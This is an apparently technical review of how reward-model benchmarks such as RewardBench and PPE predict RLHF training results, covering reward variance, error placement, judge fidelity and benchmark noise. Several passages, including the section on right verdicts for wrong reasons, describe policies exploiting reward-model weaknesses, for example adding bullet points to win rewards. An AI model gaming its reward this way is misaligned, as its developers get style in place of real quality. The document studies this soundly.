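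The advice is based on one policy and one mismatched starting model. The researchers left out reward models built on Qwen or Gemma because these split text into different tokens from the policy, which makes them complicated to use in this PPO set-up. In the comparison by Dou and colleagues, however, the ready-made, Gemma-based Skywork reward model came second among the conventional ones for all four policies, none of which was built on Gemma. Using a reward model from a different model family than the policy is therefore a risk worth testing for, but it doesn't always ruin the result.

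### Preference Proxy Evaluations

The main earlier test of whether benchmark scores predict training results used human votes to measure those results. For this test, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark presented in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One half consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The other half measures whether reward models prefer correct answers, using 2,555 prompts from five automatically graded benchmarks, with 32 answers per prompt.

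To find out which of their measurements mattered, the researchers trained nine policies that differed only in the reward model:

1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH.
2. Each of nine popular reward models scored all 128,000 answers.
3. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn place in the ranking, and the draw was the same for every reward model.
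4. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each set of 8,000 pairs with DPO.
5. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among these policies and some unaltered Llama models.

The table compares the Arena scores with the reward models' accuracy on the correctness half of PPE, where 50% is chance.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the policy |
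|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 61% | 1172 |

The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which on the usual scale means it would win about 56% of votes between the two. Each score has a margin of roughly ten points either way, so the last four policies are indistinguishable from the starting policy. Larger reward models did not always do better. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and InternLM2 7B did better than the 20-billion-parameter version.

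The best single predictor was accuracy on the human votes, or how often a reward model preferred the same answer in a pair as the human voter. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results for their benchmark. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models overall had almost no predictive value. In the half of the benchmark that tests correctness, mathematics was the most informative subject.

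A reward model's performance in its weakest areas predicted the trained model's performance better than its average did. The researchers divided the human votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and the correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's worst categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. But they examined 12 metrics across 12 domains with only nine reward models, so some high correlations could have arisen by chance.

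Among these nine reward models, a higher RewardBench rank tended to go with a lower Arena score. The researchers had picked high scorers from the RewardBench leaderboard, so the result is little evidence of whether the benchmark can separate good reward models from terrible ones. It does suggest that rankings near the top of the leaderboard didn't help in choosing among them.

PPE predicted which policies Arena visitors would prefer. The researchers did not test the nine policies on mathematics, code or knowledge, so a developer can't infer from this experiment that a reward model with a high PPE score will raise a policy's AIME score. The benchmark's human votes, most of the training prompts and the final verdicts also came from the same website, which makes prediction easier. Adjusting the Arena scores for length and formatting hardly changed the order of the policies, so style alone doesn't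 explain the results. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the Athene models, whose reward models took the first two places.

The training method matters too. With DPO, each reward model evaluated a fixed set of answers once, before training began. This is closer to best-of-N than to PPO, in which the policy keeps generating new answers during training. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

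### Other benchmarks

PPE predicted human votes well, but it did not predict PPO results well. Malik and colleagues tested their 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, both halves of PPE, and RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can look past differences in style and length. The table gives correlations calculated from their published scores, excluding the three reward models trained on flipped preferences.

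| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | +0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | +0.43 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | +0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | +0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | +0.88 | −0.29 |

All five benchmarks correlate positively with best-of-16 results and negatively with PPO results. The negative correlations arise mainly because the mismatched reward models are accurate but trained worse policies, so they don't mean that accuracy harms training. Adding back the three spoiled reward models changes RewardBench 2's correlation with PPO results from −0.72 to +0.72. A single correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reward models it includes.

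Switching to another of these benchmarks would seldom change a developer's choice by much, because their scores have correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with one another across all 17 reward models. A best-of-16 trial can't replace a training run either, because its results have a correlation of −0.54 with those of PPO among the same 14 reward models.

The best reward models also have little left to gain on the original RewardBench. *Nemotron-Cascade* calls it saturated, and *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) estimates that only about 95% of its labels are correct, in which case a reward model that scores above that may be matching mistakes. Researchers at Fudan NLP Lab, who built a rival benchmark called RMB, also found that RewardBench scores correlated poorly with the quality of trained policies. RMB scores correlated better, especially on the part where a reward model must pick the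 best of several answers instead of the better of two.

Generative reward models can have the same problem. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them. On a version of RewardBench 2 with two answers per prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 and RRM-32B scored 88.5, and the two were also within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on downstream benchmarks, but with RRM-32B, its average across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trained policies with successive checkpoints of one generative reward model, also reports that the most accurate checkpoint need not be the best one for training.

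Papers introducing benchmarks for specialised uses now often report how well the benchmark's scores correlate with downstream results, usually based on very few reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise answers that suit a particular user. With six reward models and a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters, the benchmark's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 ranking and 0.37 with the PPO ranking, both too weak to rule out chance with so few models. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best results in both tests. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-16 results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply nine reward models, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking could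 account for the difference. The researchers measured success by how closely the selected reply resembled a reference counsellor's wording, and they did not train any policies.

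## Why do equally accurate reward models train models of different quality?

Reward model accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score. The size of the gap doesn't affect it, and a mistake about two mediocre answers lowers it as much as a mistake about the best one. Reinforcement learning is affected by both the size of the gap and which answers are misranked, so two reward models with the same accuracy can produce quite different policies. A reward model may also choose correctly on a benchmark by relying on features that stop predicting quality once the policy starts writing new answers.

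### The gap between scores

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, A and B, and gives A with probability $p$. Training adjusts a number $\theta$ that sets this probability, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the reward model's scores are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the policy's average score changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\theta} = p\,(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

At even odds, this gradient is 0.25 times the gap in score. If one reward model scores A higher by 1 and another scores it higher by 0.01, both rank the answers correctly, but the gradients are 0.25 and 0.0025. With plain gradient steps and no KL penalty, raising the probability of A from 50% to 90% takes a hundred times as long with the smaller gap. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the smaller gap never gets the policy to 90%, because the best trade-off between score and penalty gives A a probability of only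 55%. With a gap of 1, that probability is practically 100%.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly sampled answers, so it is low when the policy's likely answers all get similar scores. In the two-answer case, it is $p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)^2$.

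Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the policy's average reward on a prompt by some chosen amount. The reward here can be the reward model's own score or the true reward that the score is supposed to approximate. The theorem states that

$$t \;\geq\; \frac{C}{\bar{V}^{1/3}}$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The constant $C$ depends on the chosen amount, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters.

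The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The main difficulty is proving that a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly. Razin and colleagues do this by showing that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small.

The theorem gives only a loose lower bound on the time needed. In the two-answer example, the variances differ by a factor of 10,000, so the minimum times differ by the cube root of that, about 22, while the actual times differ by a factor of 100. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, the bound uses a square root instead, which gives the full factor of 100. High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, because the reward model may strongly prefer the wrong answers.

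The researchers also prove that, for the simplified policy, accuracy can be almost irrelevant to training speed. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above the rest and ranks all the other answers in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%. The researchers prove only that such reward models exist, and nobody would build one like this. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one, because only the order of the scores matters.

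### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could measure, so they used ArmoRM, a public reward model. Their policy was Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM. One was trained only on answers from the policy itself, another only on answers from UltraFeedback, which other models had written, and the remaining three on mixtures of the two.

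They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
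| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rescaled every reward model so that its scores had a variance of 1 over all prompts together. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that share is about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy learn how to answer any one of them.

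They then trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The perfect ranker with shrunken scores raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM. This advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and could start to fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

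After one epoch (half a pass through the prompts), reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward across the six reward models other than ArmoRM. Accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28, and a simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. But the correlation for variance fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 when the researchers used a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data, another model as the true reward or another way of rescaling scores. The average still had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.89 in three of these four versions, and 0.29 in the other.

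The perfect ranker was also artificial. Shrinking the scores on half the prompts nearly removed those prompts from training, so slow progress was to be expected. The five ordinary reward models are better evidence about reward models that developers might use. The ones with high variance were also more accurate on the policy's own answers, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the effects of variance and accuracy.

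Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't solve the problem either, because it also amplifies the noise that comes from estimating gradients with a small number of sampled answers. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern.

### Does GRPO remove the problem?

GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of its group. With one answer of each kind in a group, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 1 or by 0.01, so the hundredfold difference in speed disappears. The perfect ranker's handicap would disappear too, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the thousandfold shrinkage almost exactly. Razin and colleagues tested the perfect ranker only with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

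A lack of spread can still slow GRPO down. The policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score, which can easily happen when a judge only passes or fails answers. Low variance can also mean that the reward model gives high scores only to answers the policy hardly ever writes, and rescaling a group can't help if it contains none of those answers. GRPO also magnifies small differences in score, even when they are mostly error. How well the reward model orders a typical group of the policy's answers therefore matters most for GRPO. This is closer to accuracy than to raw variance, but the accuracy has to be measured on the policy's own answers.

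### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In the two-answer example, if the policy already gives A 99% of the time, the gradient for a gap of 1 falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. The same reward model may therefore produce high reward variance with one policy and low variance with another.

Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and six policies. The table gives the increase in true reward after a short RLOO run, averaged over three repetitions. The "SFT" policies had only supervised fine-tuning, and the "Instruct" ones were Meta's finished chat models.

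| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B | GRM-Gemma 2B | Tulu 2 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia 1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
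| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score did best for four of the six policies, although its lead on the last of these is within the variation between runs. For Llama 3.2 1B SFT, the Tulu reward model did clearly better, despite scoring 16 points lower on RewardBench. One likely reason is that its training data came from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the prompts here. On UltraFeedback's answers, it agreed with the true reward 86% of the time, more often than any other reward model.

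RM-Gemma 2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, which made its own score rise the most in every run. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers, so training with it still produced the smallest gain in true reward for four of the six policies.

The researchers repeated the test with GRPO on the three policies with about 1 billion parameters. The Tulu reward model lost its advantage on Llama 3.2 1B SFT, where all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290. The choice of reward model still mattered for Pythia 1B, which gained 0.131 with GRM-Gemma and 0.067 with GRM-Llama. GRM-Llama was slightly ahead on Llama Instruct. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore doesn't make one reward model best for every policy. Low variance might also contribute to the mismatch between model lineages that Malik and colleagues found, but their results aren't enough to confirm it.

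### Where the errors fall

Two reward models can make the same number of errors but train policies of very different quality, depending on which answers they misrank. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, which form 4,950 pairs. A reward model that puts the worst answer at the top but ranks the other 99 correctly gets 99 pairs wrong, so it is 98% accurate. A second reward model that puts the best answer first but gets 99 pairs wrong among answers in the bottom half is also 98% accurate. If training continues until the policy gives only the top-scoring answer, the policy trained with the first reward model will give the worst answer, and the policy trained with the second will give the best.

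The reward model's one bad mistake hurts best-of-16 less. If the policy gives each of the 100 answers equally often, the overrated answer appears among 16 samples only 15% of the time, and the mistake has no effect in the other 85% of cases.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this with synthetic errors. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairings. They optimised the policy, also Llama 3 8B Instruct, with best-of-N and with PPO, without a KL penalty.

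They measured the outcome as the share of the available gain that the policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the imperfect reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the true reward. If training against the true reward raises $J$ by 2.0 and training against the imperfect reward model raises it by 1.5, the share is 0.75.

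Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounted for about 57% of the variation in best-of-N results and 41% in PPO results. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies with quite different losses. On one common ranking measure, the PPO policy trained with the most accurate reward model scored about the same as a policy that always came second.

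If the reward model's errors were plain random noise, this couldn't happen. As explained earlier, the share of any gain in score that is real would then depend only on the variance of quality and the variance of error. Those two variances also determine accuracy. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form. If $a$ is the accuracy on random pairs of answers, then

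$$\text{real share of the gain} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

If a reward model's errors did not depend on the answers it scored, 35% of the gain would be real at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80%, and 90% at 90%, and equally accurate reward models would always do equally well. In the experiment, some pairings were far from these figures. With one reward model as the true reward, best-of-N rarely went far enough to lower the true reward, but with another, the true reward declined under nearly every imperfect version. Some of the errors must therefore have depended on the answers, even though the researchers had flipped labels at random.

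To find out which errors mattered, Wen and colleagues sorted answers by true reward and measured accuracy on pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs for best-of-N contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a top answer and a middling one. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further towards good answers, so the reward model has to tell good answers from excellent ones. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can tell correct answers from wrong ones, so its scores may fail to capture much of this ability.

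Testing a reward model on the same subject as the policy didn't always help predict the policy's results. Accuracy on maths items correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths prompts, but at only 0.15 with PPO results on them. The PPO correlation may be so weak because PPO training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

Accuracy on the policy's own answers did not consistently predict results better than accuracy on other models' answers. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with the policy's own answers and 0.61 with the original RewardBench answers, but for best-of-N the original answers gave the higher correlation, 0.75 compared with 0.64. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation slightly, from 0.64 to as much as 0.69.

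These reward models came from the same base model and differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped. Public reward models differ in many more ways, so accuracy may predict even less when developers choose among them. The experiment also used another reward model to score the trained models, so it can't show how much of the loss would have appeared on AIME or IFEval.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

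A generative reward model writes out its reasons, which can reveal another kind of error, choosing the right answer for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues give an invented example in which someone writes that their presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and gives advice in bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points.

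A benchmark counts this as a success, but during training the policy can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic, and the judge will keep rewarding it.

This may explain the collapse described in the previous section, where two generative reward models had similar benchmark scores but only RRM-32B ruined the policy. Lai and colleagues compared the two models' reasons with reference explanations, using three measures:

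- **Label accuracy** is ordinary reward model accuracy, which counts only the verdicts.
- **Spurious correctness** is the share of those right verdicts for which the judge's reasons miss the decisive point.
- **The fidelity score** is the share of all items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right.

The fidelity score therefore equals label accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness. The PPE rows use that benchmark's human votes.

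| Measure | Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| | RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| | PPE | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Spurious correctness | HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| | RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| | PPE | 36.9 | 62.4 |
| Fidelity score | HelpSteer3 | 44.5 | 30.6 |
| | RewardBench 2 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| | PPE | 41.1 | 24.5 |

The two judges are within a point of each other on label accuracy but 14 to 17 points apart on fidelity. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer from another model and −1 otherwise. This reward rose steadily in both runs, so a narrow spread of scores can't easily explain the collapse. The policy trained with RRM-32B was learning the wrong thing rather than failing to learn.

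Still, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in size and training, so something other than the quality of their reasons could have caused the difference. For a cleaner comparison, Lai and colleagues trained two versions of a judge from each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using the same data. One version received a reward for every correct verdict. The other, trained with their R-Align method, received a reward for a correct verdict only if its reasons also matched the reference.

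Rewarding only verdicts raised the 14B judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9. R-Align raised accuracy to 76.3 and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2.

### What fidelity did for benchmark scores

The researchers used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena. They penalised answers much longer than the reference answer. The first five benchmarks in the table are automatically graded, and the last three are judge-scored.

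| Benchmark | No RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 8B, verdicts only | 8B, R-Align | Qwen3-14B | 14B, verdicts only | 14B, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.9 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.8 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
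| IFBench | 32.0 | 35.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| **Mean of these five** | **57.8** | **57.2** | **53.7** | **55.4** | **56.0** | **55.8** | **57.0** |
| WildBench | 72.8 | 79.4 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 26.5 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge | 42.9 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| **Mean of all eight** | **53.9** | **58.1** | **57.6** | **59.7** | **59.1** | **59.4** | **61.7** |

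Lai and colleagues report the mean of all eight benchmarks, which rose with every judge. The mean of the five automatically graded benchmarks, calculated here from their scores, fell from 57.8 before RLHF to between 53.7 and 57.2 afterwards. All of the average gain therefore came from the judged chat benchmarks, whose mean rose from 47.4 to between 59.6 and 69.5.

R-Align did reduce the damage elsewhere. Compared with rewarding only verdicts, it raised the mean of the five benchmarks by 1.7 points with the 8B judge and 1.2 with the 14B judge. The 8B figure includes a 5.9-point recovery on AIME 2025 and a further 3.4-point loss on IFBench. But the policy trained with the plain Qwen3-8B judge, which had no extra training, did as well on these five benchmarks as the policy trained with the best R-Align judge. The plain judge had the lowest label accuracy of the six judges on RewardBench 2, at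 82.7, compared with 89.2 for the 8B judge trained only on verdicts. Yet the latter's policy did worse on both means, though not on chat alone.

Across the judges they tested, the researchers report that label accuracy has a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with average RLHF performance, and fidelity 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only a handful of judges, and the collapsed RRM-32B run strongly influences them. Fidelity's advantage is much smaller among the six judges in the table, which don't include RRM-32B. For those six, label accuracy has a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 with the mean of all eight benchmarks, and fidelity 0.81 to 0.92.

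Fidelity also predicts chat results better than automatically graded ones. Among the same six judges, its correlation with the mean of the three chat benchmarks is 0.81 to 0.84, but only 0.21 to 0.42 with the mean of the five automatically graded ones. A fidelity score is therefore more useful to a developer who wants better chat than to one who wants better maths or code.

The measure has weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Its own spurious correctness was the lowest of any model tested, at 1.7% on RewardBench 2, as one might expect when it was grading itself. However, its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators in a check on 53 items. There can also be several good reasons for the same verdict. And a judge's written reasons may not be what determined its choice, so good reasons don't rule out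 a hidden preference for length or formatting.

### Confidence that fades under small changes

Scalar reward models output scores without reasons, but developers can test them for weak judgements by altering the text slightly. One such test, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap between two answers' scores into the reward model's confidence in the better answer. It then makes a realistic change, such as adding typos to the prompt or reformatting the answers, and measures how far that confidence falls.

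Suppose the reward model's confidence in the better answer drops from 90% to 60% after such a change. It still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy stays the same, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.4. The policy gets a much weaker signal, and a slightly larger change might reverse the ranking.

Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of change. For each, they divide the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the falls, and they use a permutation test, corrected for multiple testing, to check that the fall isn't due to chance. They judge a reward model unsuitable for a kind of input only if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a limit the developer chooses. They report that these weaknesses also affect the policy after training. That would fit the experiments on score gaps and formatting, since the test detects both kinds of problem.

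### Is moderate accuracy best?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three small T5 language models with PPO to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models, built on the text model Longformer, scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. For every quality and policy size, the best result came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

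They suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give more suitable rewards and keep training stable. The rewards from the best-performing reward model varied more during training than those from the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. This comparison doesn't test the theory of reward variance, which is about variation between answers to the same prompt.

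The most accurate reward models in this study reached only 69% accuracy on relevance, 77% on factuality and 70% on completeness. Three other reward models scored the final policies, and their accuracies were barely higher, at 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. A policy could therefore have scored well by producing outputs that these models overrated.

Chance could also produce this pattern. The listed settings include a single random seed, and the surface plots of the results have no error bars. If ten reward models were equally useful and their policies differed only by luck, the most accurate one would produce the best policy one time in ten. The best policy would usually come from a reward model somewhere between the most and least accurate.

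Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model design, and they call for tests on larger models. Later experiments on larger models give little support to the idea that moderate accuracy is best. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy and policy quality tended to rise together. Dou and colleagues got a better policy from the more accurate of their own two conventional reward models. Malik and colleagues' PPO results levelled off at higher accuracy but didn't clearly fall.

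Razin and colleagues cite the T5 study only as evidence that accuracy alone can't identify the best reward model. Under their theory, a reward model can be good or bad at almost any level of accuracy, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the less accurate of two models that have the same score gaps and perform equally well on the policy's own answers.

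## When is a small score difference larger than noise?

Many of the effects of a better reward model are only one to five points, and two equally good policies can differ by that much through luck. A policy may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and the test includes only a small selection of the questions it could have contained. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the formulas pollsters use apply to benchmarks too. Much current practice follows this approach, which measures the noise in comparing two finished policies but leaves out variation between training runs.

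### From one score to a difference

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If a policy answers each of $n$ questions once and gets a share $p$ of them right, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 43% to 57%.

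For the difference between two policies, the simplest calculation treats their errors as unrelated:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

This is the right formula if the policies answered different questions. In most reward model comparisons they answer the same ones, which allows a more precise paired comparison. Questions that both policies get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is better. Only the disagreements matter. If policy A alone is right on $b$ questions and policy B alone on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and

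$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose model A answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 600. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a two-point lead could easily be noise. If the models disagree on only 100 questions, with A right on 60 and B right on 40, the paired standard error is 1.0 point and the lead is two standard errors. If their results were independent, they would disagree on about 476 questions, and pairing would not reduce the standard error.

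Real models fall between these cases. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. At 50% accuracy, two such models disagree on about a quarter of the questions, half as many as they would if their answers were unrelated. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) reached a similar result with 40 pairs from a public leaderboard, where Miller's unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test. Readers who have only the published scores can use Wang's result to estimate the paired standard error.

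### Five points on GSM8K

The largest maths gain in the Tülu 2 comparison was on GSM8K, where the policy scored 53.0 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 58.0 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The noise in that difference depends on how many questions Ivison and colleagues used. They mention only "the test set of GSM", which has 1,319 questions, each worth 0.08 points. But the nine GSM8K scores they list for the SFT model and their main PPO policies are all multiples of 0.5. With the full test set, that would happen by chance about one time in two million. They probably used 200 questions, each worth half a point.

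| Questions | Unpaired standard error | Paired, by Wang's rule | Five points, in paired standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,319 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The gain would be convincing on the full test set, but on 200 questions it amounts to ten more correct answers, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in six. Comparing the policies' answers question by question could still show whether the gain is larger than noise. The difference would reach 1.96 standard errors if the policies disagreed on 26 questions or fewer. At 26, the higher-scoring policy would be right on 18 and the other on 8.

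### Answer noise and question noise

Researchers can reduce noise without adding questions by sampling several answers to each one, as in avg@k. This reduces answer noise, which arises because a policy can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. It doesn't reduce question noise, which comes from the selection of questions and would remain even if researchers knew exactly how often the policy solves each one.

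Let $x$ be the share of attempts at a question that succeed. With $k$ answers per question, Miller's formula for a single policy's score is

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(x(1-x)\big)}{k}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is question noise, and the second is answer noise. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6 for a single answer. On a 30-problem test like AIME, the standard error would then be 9.1 points with one answer per problem, 6.5 with four and 5.4 with 64. Even with unlimited answers, it would still be about 5.3 points.

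Comparing two policies on the same problems also removes some of the question noise, because an unusually hard set of problems lowers both scores. The formula becomes

$$SE_{A-B}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(x_A - x_B) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(x_A(1-x_A)\big) + \operatorname{mean}\big(x_B(1-x_B)\big)}{k}\right]$$

Question noise now depends only on how much the gap between the two policies varies from question to question. There is none if one policy is four points better on every question, but a lot if it is 40 points better on some and 32 points worse on others.

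Wang found that answer noise is usually the larger part of the noise, so averaging over many answers per problem helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a code test with 164 problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem lowers it to 2–4 points.

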